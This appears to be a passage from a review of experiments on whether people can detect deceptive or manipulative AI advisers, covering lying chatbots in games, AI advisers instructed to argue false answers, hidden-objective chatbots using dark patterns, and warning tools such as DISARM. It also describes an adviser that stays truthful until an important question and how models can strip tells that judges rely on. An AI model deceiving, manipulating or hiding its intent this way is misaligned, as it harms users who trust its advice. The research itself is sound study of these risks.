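That equals the average for strangers judging human lies from short recordings. The match is partly luck, because the lies were of different kinds, but players who had been warned and could ask up to eight questions did no better than those passive judges.

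Asking more questions didn't seem to help. Players who used all eight were right 56.4% of the time. In about two thirds of games, players asked both chatbots much the same questions, which made no clear difference. Players accused a chatbot outright in 37% of games and were right in 50.6% of those, compared with 60.2% of the rest. Candussio and colleagues suggest that an accusation lets the liar give a convincing denial. The gap could also be due to chance, or players may have made accusations when they were already stuck. Still, an accusation is unlikely to produce a confession. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), the much older GPT-3.5 stuck to its lies under follow-up questions more than 80% of the time without being told to.

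### What gave the liar away

Candussio and colleagues then compared the two chatbots' 2,269 answers.

| Feature | Honest chatbot | Lying chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Words per answer | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Answers with a hedge, such as "perhaps" or "I don't remember" | 16.6% | 29.8% |
| Questions put back to the player, per answer | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The lying AI gave slightly shorter answers, hedged more, and deflected three times as many questions by asking another question. This deflection is the main reason the paper calls it less helpful. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to identify the liar from these differences and the use of ellipses. It was right 75.6% of the time on games it hadn't seen in training, a d′ of about 1. Of these clues, deflection was the most useful and length the least useful.

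The researchers conclude that players missed an available signal. That is probably true, but comparing players with the statistical model is a bit unfair, because the model had learned from hundreds of games labeled with the correct answers and a first-time player had seen none. Each chatbot gave fewer than three answers in an average game, so the liar asked about one question back and the honest chatbot asked a third of one. Players would be unlikely to notice a difference of four words. A cruder rule, shutting off whichever chatbot wrote less, was right 60.8% of the time, and its four-point lead over the players could be due to chance. The researchers also inferred from the players' low score that their verdicts didn't follow any of these features, without checking this directly.

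*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did make that check, though for a different judgement. In the study, 786 people worked on short tasks in text-chat groups of three, some of which secretly included AI teammates. Afterwards, people could barely tell which teammates were AI, if at all (a d′ of 0.12, with a margin of error that includes zero). Yet in groups with one AI and two people, a statistical model using features such as word choice and tone picked out the AI 95.3% of the time. People's verdicts were essentially unrelated to those features. They went by things like speed, fluency and whether a teammate sounded scripted, which had little to do with who was human. This result makes it more believable that players of the detective game overlooked usable clues, although spotting an AI isn't the same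 as spotting a lie, and nobody had warned these people to look for one.

People may fail to use a good clue even when they are told about it. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged human statements with advice from an automated lie detector. Given one lie and one truth at random, the detector would rate the lie as more suspicious 90% of the time. People who had its advice would do so only 76% of the time, so they would have done better by following it.

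### Whether the clues would last

The clearest clue may have come from the prompt. In all three cases, the liar is instructed to divert the conversation if the detective asks about a particular point, and asking a question back is an obvious way to do that. The honest chatbot is instructed to explain anything it leaves out, which takes extra words. A liar instructed to give direct, detailed and false answers might not show the same signs.

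A model cast as the villain of a detective story may also write the way fictional suspects talk. Role-play can mislead even detectors that examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these detectors on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many of the detectors failed to flag the falsehoods.

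Newer models do leave traces in a similar game, but not quite the same ones. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves who know one another and try to pass as villagers, while the villagers try to vote them out. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, analysed 150 games that 12 language models played in Chinese. The wolves hedged more than ordinary villagers but also used more words expressing certainty, and all the differences were small. Human raters who didn't know the roles scored the wolves higher for over-explaining themselves, which fits poorly with the idea that liars say less. Five language models, each shown a single remark and a few labelled examples, correctly told wolves from villagers 61% to 70% of the time. Nobody checked which remarks were false, so these are signs of playing a wolf and not necessarily of lying.

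Evasiveness may be the more general pattern. In 1,100 simulated games of Among Us, which also has hidden impostors, *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models misled one another mostly by being vague and less often by stating outright falsehoods. But a player who learned to distrust short answers in one game could easily accuse the wrong party in another.

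A model can also remove a clue if it knows which one the judge is using. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) tested this with written stories about real and invented experiences. People who judged whether the stories were true couldn't tell them apart, but people who rated only how detailed each story was rated the true ones higher, by 0.30 standard deviations. The researchers then told GPT-4o that readers would be going by detail and had it rewrite the invented stories, and the difference disappeared (−0.04). When GPT-4o rewrote the same invented stories to fool software that looked for particular words, people rating detail still rated the true ones higher (0.36).

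The rewriting that fooled the readers left another clue, which was length. True stories averaged 360 words and the rewritten lies 242, a much bigger gap than before the rewriting, partly because the prompt asked GPT-4o to keep the stories about as long as they had been. A reader who counted words could therefore have caught many of the lies, though telling the model to write more could remove this clue.

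Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, ran a similar contest with a trained classifier as the judge instead of a person. The classifier judged 78% of stories correctly, and the researchers used only those it had judged both correctly and confidently. With up to ten attempts and feedback after each, the Llama 3.3 model made 90.6% of the lies pass as true, compared with 52.7% for people. Even when the model was prompted only to paraphrase, with no mention of lying, 35.4% of the lies passed as true after a single attempt.

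Llama hardly ever made a true story look false (4.2%, compared with 52.2% for people). The classifier seemed to judge its prose truthful whatever it was trying to do. That matters less in the detective game, where both suspects write in the same polished style and the statistical model uses the differences between them, but someone dealing with a single AI has no honest one to compare it with.

These experiments changed human lies, so they don't show directly what would happen to the clues in the detective game, but those clues look at least as easy to remove. An operator could tell the liar to answer fully, avoid hedging and never reply with a question. Training could go further. In *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), human Werewolf players correctly identified GPT-4o as an AI 76.6% of the time, but they identified a model trained for the game only 48.9% of the time. Training might remove signs of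 lying too, though these figures only measure how often players recognized an AI.

### Other games against deceptive models

Most experiments that pit people against deceptive models report who won, not how often people spotted the liar. Playing as the wolves, the specially trained model won seven of ten Werewolf games against skilled human players. In He, Huang and colleagues' *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026), teams of villagers made up of one person and several models also won seven of ten. Ten games are too few to conclude much from, and winning depends on teammates and tactics as well as lie detection.

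In games between models, He and colleagues found that the wolves won 45% of games when they were models that tended to go along with others, compared with 10% when they were pushier models. A judge who watches for an AI that argues hard may therefore overlook one that agrees with everyone.

Models may also hide better than people do. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, had GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf, and guess who the secret mafia members were. Its guesses were less accurate for games played by models than for games played by people, though human readers might have found different clues.

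Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured how well people judge honesty in Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, they recruited players from Diplomacy forums for 24 games against Cicero, an AI that Meta introduced in 2022. The players knew a computer was taking part. They marked each message they sent as honest or not, and each message they received as a lie or the truth.

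The players were poor at catching one another's lies. Senders said that 45 of the 2,276 messages between people were lies, and recipients caught five of them. Recipients also called 157 honest messages lies. The hit rate was therefore 11% and the false alarm rate 7%, which gives a d′ of about 0.25, though this estimate is very rough because there were only five hits.

Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. Yet an automated check found that Cicero went back on a promised move in only 0.76% of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. The check made many mistakes, and a player can lie without breaking a promise about a move, so nobody knows exactly how many of the accusations were wrong, but most probably were. By the end of a game, players could usually tell which opponents were Cicero, and they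 seem to have distrusted it more for being a machine than for anything it did.

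## The adviser that is wrong every time

Most of the people in the experiments so far dealt with an AI once. Someone who uses the same assistant for months can also judge it by its past answers, and might eventually notice if it is misleading. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this.

Each participant first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (the answer is forward). The questions were tricky enough that people in the first experiment got only 49% right, about what guessing would give.

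They then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with "an advisor". This was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Each participant had felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but had got two right and two wrong. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the correct answer on all four, on two or on none. Even the adviser that was always wrong agreed with the participant twice, because the participant was wrong on those questions too.

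On the fifth question, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched. In the first experiment, the software showed participants the correct answer after each conversation (ground-truth feedback). The second experiment was the same but without this feedback.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and correct, with feedback | Sure and correct, no feedback |
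|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

The table shows the share of people whose final answer to the fifth question matched the adviser's. The "unsure" columns cover the first two experiments, where the fifth question was one the participant had little confidence about (just over 20% on average). Four wrong answers in a row made people rely less on the adviser only when they got feedback.

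People this unsure change their answers easily. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of them would have switched by chance. In the first experiment, the final conversation raised average confidence from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The 61% who followed the adviser that had been wrong every time until then lost little by it, because it was right about half the time on the fifth question. But they couldn't have known that, and its record gave them good reason to keep their own answer.

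The third experiment was a harder test for the adviser because it always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which was the one each person was most confidently right about (95% confidence on average). The researchers also assigned feedback at random, which makes the comparison cleaner than one between two experiments run at different times. Only 21% of people with feedback gave in to the adviser that had always been wrong, compared with 48% of people without feedback. The 48% is higher than the 38% who gave in to the adviser that had always been right, though the difference could be chance.

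### Why experience alone taught so little

People without feedback did notice some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. But its wrong answers didn't make them trust it less later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. *When AI Persuades* (2026) similarly found that people's trust depended on the explanation in front of them and hardly at all on whether the previous one had been misleading.

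Trust mostly started high and fell when feedback gave people a reason to lower it. The researchers had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good adviser. In the first experiment, people sided with the always-wrong adviser in 56% of disagreements on the first question and 35% by the fourth. The second experiment found no such decline.

Feedback this quick and clear is unusual. Someone who takes an AI's advice on an investment or a job application may wait months for the result, which also depends on many other things. Some questions, such as who was to blame for a quarrel, never get an agreed answer. People also tend to ask an AI about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting its mistakes themselves.

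The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. People with money at stake might have been more careful, and people might learn more over months of use than in five short chats. The comparison between feedback and no feedback comes entirely from these students.

### Bare hints and human advisers

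Half of the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a line from "the LLM Assistant" giving what it called the correct answer. These hints persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, while conversations persuaded 42%, so most of the adviser's influence came from what it said to support its answer.

The record mattered for hints too. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may therefore have used the adviser's record to judge its accuracy, much as they would with a thermometer, without forming a view of its character. The evidence for this is mixed, because the record affected people's confidence somewhat more in conversations than with hints.

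The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisers. The 263 people who took advice were American adults recruited online, and all got feedback. Across the five questions, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

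A good record may have helped the human advisers less because they often explained correct answers badly. Even when arguing for a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that helium lets a balloon defy gravity. A participant who then learned that the answer was right could reasonably think the adviser had been lucky. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people expect machines to be more consistent than humans, so they treat a machine's record as a better guide to its next answer.

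### Mistaken or instructed to mislead?

After the last conversation, participants rated on scales from 1 to 7 how often the adviser had been wrong, how likely it was to have "made errors or had incorrect information", and how likely it was that someone had intentionally instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. The table shows the average ratings from the first and fourth experiments, where everyone received feedback.

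| Adviser and record | How often wrong | Likely mistaken | Likely instructed to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, always right | 3.0 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4.5, right half the time | 4.6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4.5, always wrong | 5.6 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5, always right | 2.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5, right half the time | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Human, always right | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Human, right half the time | 4.0 | 4.6 | 4.4 |

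People judged fairly well how often the adviser was wrong, but not why it was wrong. As the errors increased, they thought it more likely that the adviser was mistaken and, by almost the same amount, more likely that it had been instructed to mislead. In fact, GPT-4.5 could answer the questions correctly when nobody told it to do otherwise. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at distinguishing ignorance from malice.

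That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The two explanations had separate scales, so someone who thought both quite likely could rate both highly. The experiments also had no AI adviser that was honestly mistaken most of the time, so there is no false alarm rate, and we can't tell whether people would have rated an incompetent adviser any differently. The ratings do show that people who had watched an adviser fail four times out of four still considered an innocent explanation about as likely as a guilty one.

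They may also have been more suspicious than ordinary users would be. The consent form said that the study involved some deception, which may be why even the always-right GPT-4.5 got 4.2 for being under instructions to mislead. (It had also just argued for a wrong answer with about half of its participants.)

The record itself could have told them more if they had known how good the model normally was. An adviser that only guesses between two answers will be wrong four times running once in 16 attempts. An honest one that gets 80% of such questions right will do it about once in 625, if its errors are independent:

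0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

So four wrong answers in a row are strong evidence of intent to mislead if the adviser is known to be competent, but weak evidence if it might know nothing. The calculation overstates the case for suspicion, because the questions were full of popular misconceptions, and an honest adviser that shared them could get several wrong in a row.

One result suggests that people can detect something about an adviser's intent even without feedback. In the third experiment, students who got no feedback thought the always-wrong adviser was more likely to have instructions to mislead than the always-right one, although the two had disagreed with them equally often. The second experiment showed no clear difference. The suspicion also did little to protect the students, since 48% of them had just let the always-wrong adviser talk them out of a correct answer. As with the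 shoppers, the survey question itself may have prompted some of the suspicion.

Other research suggests that people readily attribute an AI's strange output to error. Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, showed 28 people an invented exchange in which an AI planning a holiday in Hawaii recommended a hotel inside a volcano and described flying dogs. The interviewees mentioned unintended error 19 times and deception seven times. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* (2025), people read replies that didn't fit the conversation. They explained these replies as misunderstandings 455 times when the study presented them as an AI's and 177 times when it presented them as a person's. GPT-5's ratings in the table don't show this leniency, possibly because those participants had feedback and a warning about deception.

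Whether an adviser is mistaken or misleading affects what a user should do next. A mistaken adviser may still be useful on subjects where it does well, while a misleading one may do well only where it has nothing to gain.

### When the truth had an advantage

Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on whether AI persuades people more easily of true claims than of false ones. Jones and colleagues found that the answer depends on how confident the listener is. They pooled data from all four experiments, using 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record didn't indicate whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for a true answer and 71% of the time when it argued for a false one.

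The truth advantage was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. It grew mainly because people who were initially right became harder to mislead as their confidence rose. The AI's estimated success with them fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence. Among people who were initially wrong, it fell only from 83% to 77%.

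This mostly helps people who already know the answer. Participants were at least 90% confident in their answers to only 21% of the questions, and 45% of those answers were wrong. Students who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no harder to persuade about it, though few had studied any of the subjects to an advanced level. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

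The advantage also depended on conversation. Without feedback, students followed 25% of the true hints that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. In a conversation, an adviser has to defend its answer, and some false answers are hard to defend. One question was when a jar is half full if the sourdough starter in it doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 instead of the correct answer, day 9, it gave up in 54% of conversations.

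GPT-5 didn't concede in any of its 702 conversations. This is partly because the researchers had dropped the questions on which GPT-4.5 conceded most often, but GPT-4.5 had also conceded on some of the questions that remained. When a model never concedes, people lose one way of detecting a false claim through conversation. On the fifth question, GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with true answers and 63% with false ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones.

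When humans had to argue for a false answer after choosing the true one themselves, they succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 43% when they argued for a false answer they had chosen. People may argue half-heartedly for things they don't believe, or unintentionally show their disbelief. The experiments provide no similar comparison for the AI.

OpenAI shut down GPT-4.5 in July 2025 and plans to shut down the version of GPT-5 used here on December 11, 2026, according to *Deprecations*, its list of models being retired. Nobody can repeat the first three experiments exactly, and newer models may be even better at defending a false answer.

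### What a good record can't show

Feedback helped people resist an adviser that had always been wrong, but it made them easier to mislead when the adviser had always been right. In the third experiment, the previously accurate adviser talked 38% of people out of a correct answer when they had no feedback on its record, and 67% when they did. Jones and colleagues don't test this difference, but with roughly 50 people in each group it is unlikely to be chance. The feedback was accurate, and people sensibly concluded from it that they could trust the adviser, which left them more likely to accept its fifth answer, which was wrong.

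The adviser hadn't planned this, because the researchers chose which answers it argued for. But an adviser with a hidden objective could do the same thing deliberately, by being helpful until an important question came up. A record of good answers would then reveal little about its intentions. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why:

odds of dishonesty after the record = odds before × (chance of this record from a dishonest adviser ÷ chance of this record from an honest one)

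Suppose one adviser in ten is dishonest and honest advisers are always right. A dishonest adviser that misleads at random half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of answering four questions correctly. One that waits for an important question before misleading is certain to answer all four correctly if none of them is important.

| How dishonest advisers behave | Chance of dishonesty after 4 right answers | After 20 right answers |
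|---|---|---|
| All mislead at random, half the time | 0.7% | almost zero |
| Half mislead at random, half wait | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| All wait | 10% | 10% |

A long record of correct answers rules out advisers that lie carelessly, but not those that wait before lying. If all dishonest advisers wait, four hundred correct answers are no more reassuring than four.

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser with uncertain motives. The adviser becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it then gains by using that credibility to deceive.

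People do this in practice. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), senders told receivers in each round which of two states was true. Some senders were computers that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong. Receivers learned after every round whether the message had been true, and the fifth round counted for several times as much as any other.

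About a quarter of the human senders told the truth four times and lied in the fifth round. This strategy earned them more than the others people used. Most receivers who had heard four truths were no more cautious in the important fifth round. In the standard version of the game, these receivers were slightly more likely to be facing a person about to lie than a truthful computer.

A good record is still evidence of competence, which matters because an incompetent adviser can do plenty of harm. It is also better evidence of honesty if the adviser had as much to gain from misleading people on the earlier questions, or couldn't tell which questions mattered, because it would then be difficult to wait for the right moment to deceive. The bookshop's assistant can easily tell which questions matter, so even a thousand truthful answers about delivery times would be very weak evidence of how honestly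 it will describe a sponsored novel.

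## Warning people while an AI manipulates them

An AI adviser could be honest until an important question comes up, and its past record wouldn't reveal this, so people may need help when it tries to mislead them. In 2026, two research teams tested software that runs alongside a chat and warns the user when the AI is manipulating them. Both found that the warnings reduced the AI's influence, but neither tested whether they help people tell a dishonest adviser from an honest one.

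### An interface that knew the adviser's plan

In the larger experiment from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and always had a harmful hidden objective. If someone asked about managing money, for instance, it might nudge them towards risky decisions.

About half of the participants had an ordinary chat window. The rest used an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative and identified the kind of pressure in its latest reply. From then on, a tag marked every reply that used a manipulative tactic. Participants could click on a tagged reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic (flattery, for example), how it might affect the reader and the hidden incentive it might serve.

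With the ordinary window, participants' ratings of a belief moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's objective. With DISARM, the ratings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. DISARM users also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and thought its advice was more biased.

Some of the 78% may not reflect better judgement. The interface showed people which way the chatbot was pushing them, so they could correct their rating without weighing the arguments. Some may also have wanted to look hard to fool. But their messages suggest that many examined the advice. They argued with its substance in 28% of messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%. Another 40% showed no resistance, though that figure includes messages people sent before the notice appeared.

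DISARM's main limitation is that it didn't detect manipulation. The researchers had the chatbot plan each reply before writing it, choosing at most one tactic and one incentive, and the interface displayed the plan. This was a sensible way to test what accurate warnings can do. But a shop that wants to steer its customers won't share its assistant's plans, and detectors that read a model's internal activity also need access that customers lack, so a tool for ordinary users would have to work from the text.

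The researchers had tried that first. Two of them and a language model separately labelled 100 replies. The two researchers agreed only moderately with each other, and the model hardly agreed with them.

### Disagreement over what counts as manipulation

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the fact that two people labelling at random will sometimes agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

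Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. If two people each call half of the replies manipulative, they would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, kappa is (0.75 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.5. The last column of the table uses the same assumption to show roughly what DISARM's kappas mean.

| Who labelled the replies | Kappa | Equivalent agreement on a yes-or-no label |
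|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 0.352 to 0.486 | 68% to 74% |
| Researchers and classifier | 0.010 to 0.106 | 51% to 55% |

Raters in other projects have also struggled to agree. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), five students judged whether conversations contained manipulation, with a kappa of 0.43 on a version of the statistic for several raters. They found accusation, denial and feigned innocence especially hard to judge. People labelling courtroom dialogues for *CLAIM* (2025) agreed more on whether a dialogue was manipulative (0.68) than on which techniques it used (0.41 on a related statistic). Shen and colleagues had two trained raters score 17 conversations for manipulation from 1 to 5. The raters gave the same score to only six, although their scores were correlated.

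This disagreement limits any detector that works from text, because developers need agreed answers to train and test it. It also means two careful people could read the same transcript and disagree about whether the AI manipulated anyone. Specific labels such as "false urgency" may be the least reliable part of a warning, even though they make it look well founded.

### Resistance without recognition

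Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested software that had to detect manipulation on its own. They had 150 Americans plan a week in Paris and research a presentation about social media, with help from a chatbot running on GPT-4o. They instructed the chatbot to include a "dark pattern", a design that steers people against their interests, in ten of its 28 replies. The five kinds were flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in a topic the user hadn't asked about, and encouraging something harmful.

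Participants made a choice after each of these replies. In one case, the chatbot described one hotel warmly and a nearby alternative in a single plain sentence. The hotel it favoured cost more and had lower ratings, which participants could check through links to the real listings.

Participants could also flag any reply they thought contained a dark pattern. Some received a briefing on the five patterns beforehand, and some of these also practiced writing one. Others had an animated dog next to the chat that barked when a classifier detected a pattern. The software then named the suspected pattern and asked a question to make the user think. Some users could dismiss this warning, while others had to type a reply before continuing.

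| Help (30 people per group) | Followed the AI's steering | Manipulative replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Warning that required a reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Overall, 80% of participants flagged none of the ten manipulative replies. Yet people who got the dismissable warning followed the chatbot's steering 18 percentage points less often than people who got no help. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on that drop runs from 8 to 28 points. With this warning, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% without help.

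The other drops could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the compulsory reply to work best, because making people stop and think has reduced over-reliance on AI in other experiments. The reply seemed to weaken the warning, but the difference between the two kinds of warning could also be due to chance.

People can resist steering without recognising it, because choosing a hotel only requires judging the hotels. Someone who hears a bark, checks the listings and picks the cheaper, better-rated one doesn't need an opinion about the chatbot's honesty. Flagging a reply requires that opinion and an extra click, and it was somewhat pointless for people with the dog, which had already flagged the reply for them. But they didn't report more dark patterns in a survey afterwards either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that a quick warning may work without much deliberation, though they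 didn't measure how people thought about it.

Participants didn't necessarily resist the manipulation they recognized, either. They flagged the AI's claims of human experience more than any other pattern (14%), but followed the suggestions that came with those claims 73% of the time.

However, following a suggestion wasn't always a mistake. The flattery instruction had the chatbot compliment the user's taste and then make one suggestion. The experiment counted accepting that suggestion as giving in, even though it could have been good. It also counted unanswered choices as resistance, and participants left 18% of the choices at the end of the two tasks blank. The hotel result is easier to interpret than the overall drop because one hotel was better on both price and ratings.

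### Warnings that need no detector

Some warnings work without detecting manipulation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, gave people a short, general warning before a political conversation with a chatbot, telling them that language models can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may present one side of an issue. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the chatbot's effect on opinions by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale.

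One group also learned which way the chatbot would argue. That made no detectable difference, which suggests that some of DISARM's effect might come from the notice itself rather than the details about tactics and incentives. The DISARM experiment can't separate the two effects, because everyone with the interface got all its features at once.

A notice that only identifies a chatbot as an AI reduces its influence much less than one that also reveals its instructions. Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a persuasive bot from a policy campaign. The bot moved opinions by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew it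 was an AI, so the label added no new information. When a notice also quoted the bot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

These results look better than those for the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book shop, or for the savers who learned that their chatbot was run by a bank with an interest in their choice. The task may explain part of the difference, because someone wary of a political argument can keep their earlier opinion, while a saver choosing between two unfamiliar plans doesn't have one.

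A disclosure of instructions also depends on the operator telling the truth. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit. A general warning doesn't depend on the operator's honesty, but it applies equally to every chatbot, including honest ones.

### Why people overrule lie-detection software

A warning that an AI is being dishonest is an accusation, and people are reluctant to accept accusations from software. The evidence for this reluctance comes from programs that judge statements written by humans.

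In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), volunteers wrote true and false statements about their weekend plans, and the researchers trained a program that judged 67% of them correctly. Another 2,040 people then judged one statement each, with a 50p bonus if they were right. They knew that half of the statements were lies, but only 19% of those without the program accused the writer of lying, and this group's accuracy was no better than chance.

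When the program's verdict appeared automatically, judges followed 87% of "true" verdicts and 40% of "lie" verdicts. Another group could buy the verdict for 5p, and only 31% did. Those buyers followed 85% of the "lie" verdicts, but so few people bought one that the group's accuracy stayed at about chance. A warning tool that users have to request may therefore miss most of them, including people who see no reason for suspicion.

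The judges had some reason to hesitate. The program wrongly accused 47% of the honest writers, and an accusation could cost a writer money. They might have trusted a more accurate program more, and *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* tests this. Its 373 participants read short accounts of events such as car accidents, along with verdicts from what they believed was an AI lie detector. The researchers had made up the verdicts so that they were right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants saw each verdict on a scale from certain lie to certain truth and gave their own on the same scale.

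The researchers scored these ratings by AUC, the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen truth. A judge who guesses scores 0.5, and one who rates every lie as more suspicious than every truth scores 1. The curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate as the cut-off for calling a statement a lie moves from only the most suspicious statements to nearly all of them.

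| Detector | AUC of the detector alone | AUC of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Right 89% of the time | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Right 54% of the time | 0.54 | 0.57 |

By the formula used for the detective game, an AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8, and 0.76 to about 1.0. People with the good detector did worse than the detector itself but far better than people normally do without help. The small improvement with the poor detector could be due to chance. *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors* (Setionago, 2026) reports the AUC of 0.76 as "a detection rate of 76%", but an AUC is not the share of correct verdicts.

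People moved the rating an average of 19 points out of 100 towards "true" when the detector's verdict was "lie", but only 5 points towards "lie" when its verdict was "true". They also moved further from more confident verdicts of "lie". This is partly arithmetic, since anyone who keeps their own ratings near the middle of the scale will end up further from an extreme verdict. But their adjustments didn't grow in the same way for confident verdicts of "true", so reluctance to accuse probably played a part.

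Reluctance alone can't explain the lower AUC, because moving every rating towards "true" by the same amount would have kept the statements in the same order and left the AUC unchanged. People must have adjusted some ratings more than others, in ways that didn't match whether the statements were true. Those who thought they were better than the detector at spotting lies tended to depart further from it. Nobody earned anything for accuracy, though, so they may have tried less hard than people with something at stake.

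People may be more willing to accept accusations against an AI than against a person, because calling a chatbot manipulative doesn't hurt anyone's feelings or cost a stranger a bonus. The Diplomacy players accused Cicero of lying roughly twice as often as they accused one another. DISARM's users also seem to have acted on its warnings. With an AI, the problem may instead be that people accept false warnings too easily.

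### What a wrong warning costs

Among people who could dismiss AI Watchdog's warnings, about a third of the warnings were wrong. Its classifier flagged about 8.7 of the ten manipulative replies (a hit rate of 87%) and 4.1 of the other 18 (a false alarm rate of 23%). But more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative by design, and few real assistants are likely to manipulate that often. The table shows how the same classifier would perform at other base rates.

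| Manipulative replies | Warnings per 1,000 replies | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (as in the experiment) | 457 | 68% |
| 10% | 291 | 30% |
| 1% | 233 | 4% |

In the bottom row, someone who took every warning seriously would doubt 224 harmless replies to catch nine manipulative ones. People would more likely learn to ignore the warnings. The classifier might also do worse outside the experiment, where manipulation may not fit the five definitions it was given. Those definitions described fairly obvious behaviour. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the replies without seeing the script and agreed with a kappa of 0.78, much higher than for DISARM's replies.

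None of these experiments compared how a warning changes people's responses to an honest adviser and to a dishonest one. Both groups in the DISARM experiment talked to the manipulative chatbot, and all the political chatbots had instructions to persuade. AI Watchdog's participants made some choices after ordinary, helpful replies, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report compliance only for manipulative replies. The 18-point drop in compliance could therefore mean that people became more discerning, or that the barking-dog warning made them turn down suggestions in general.

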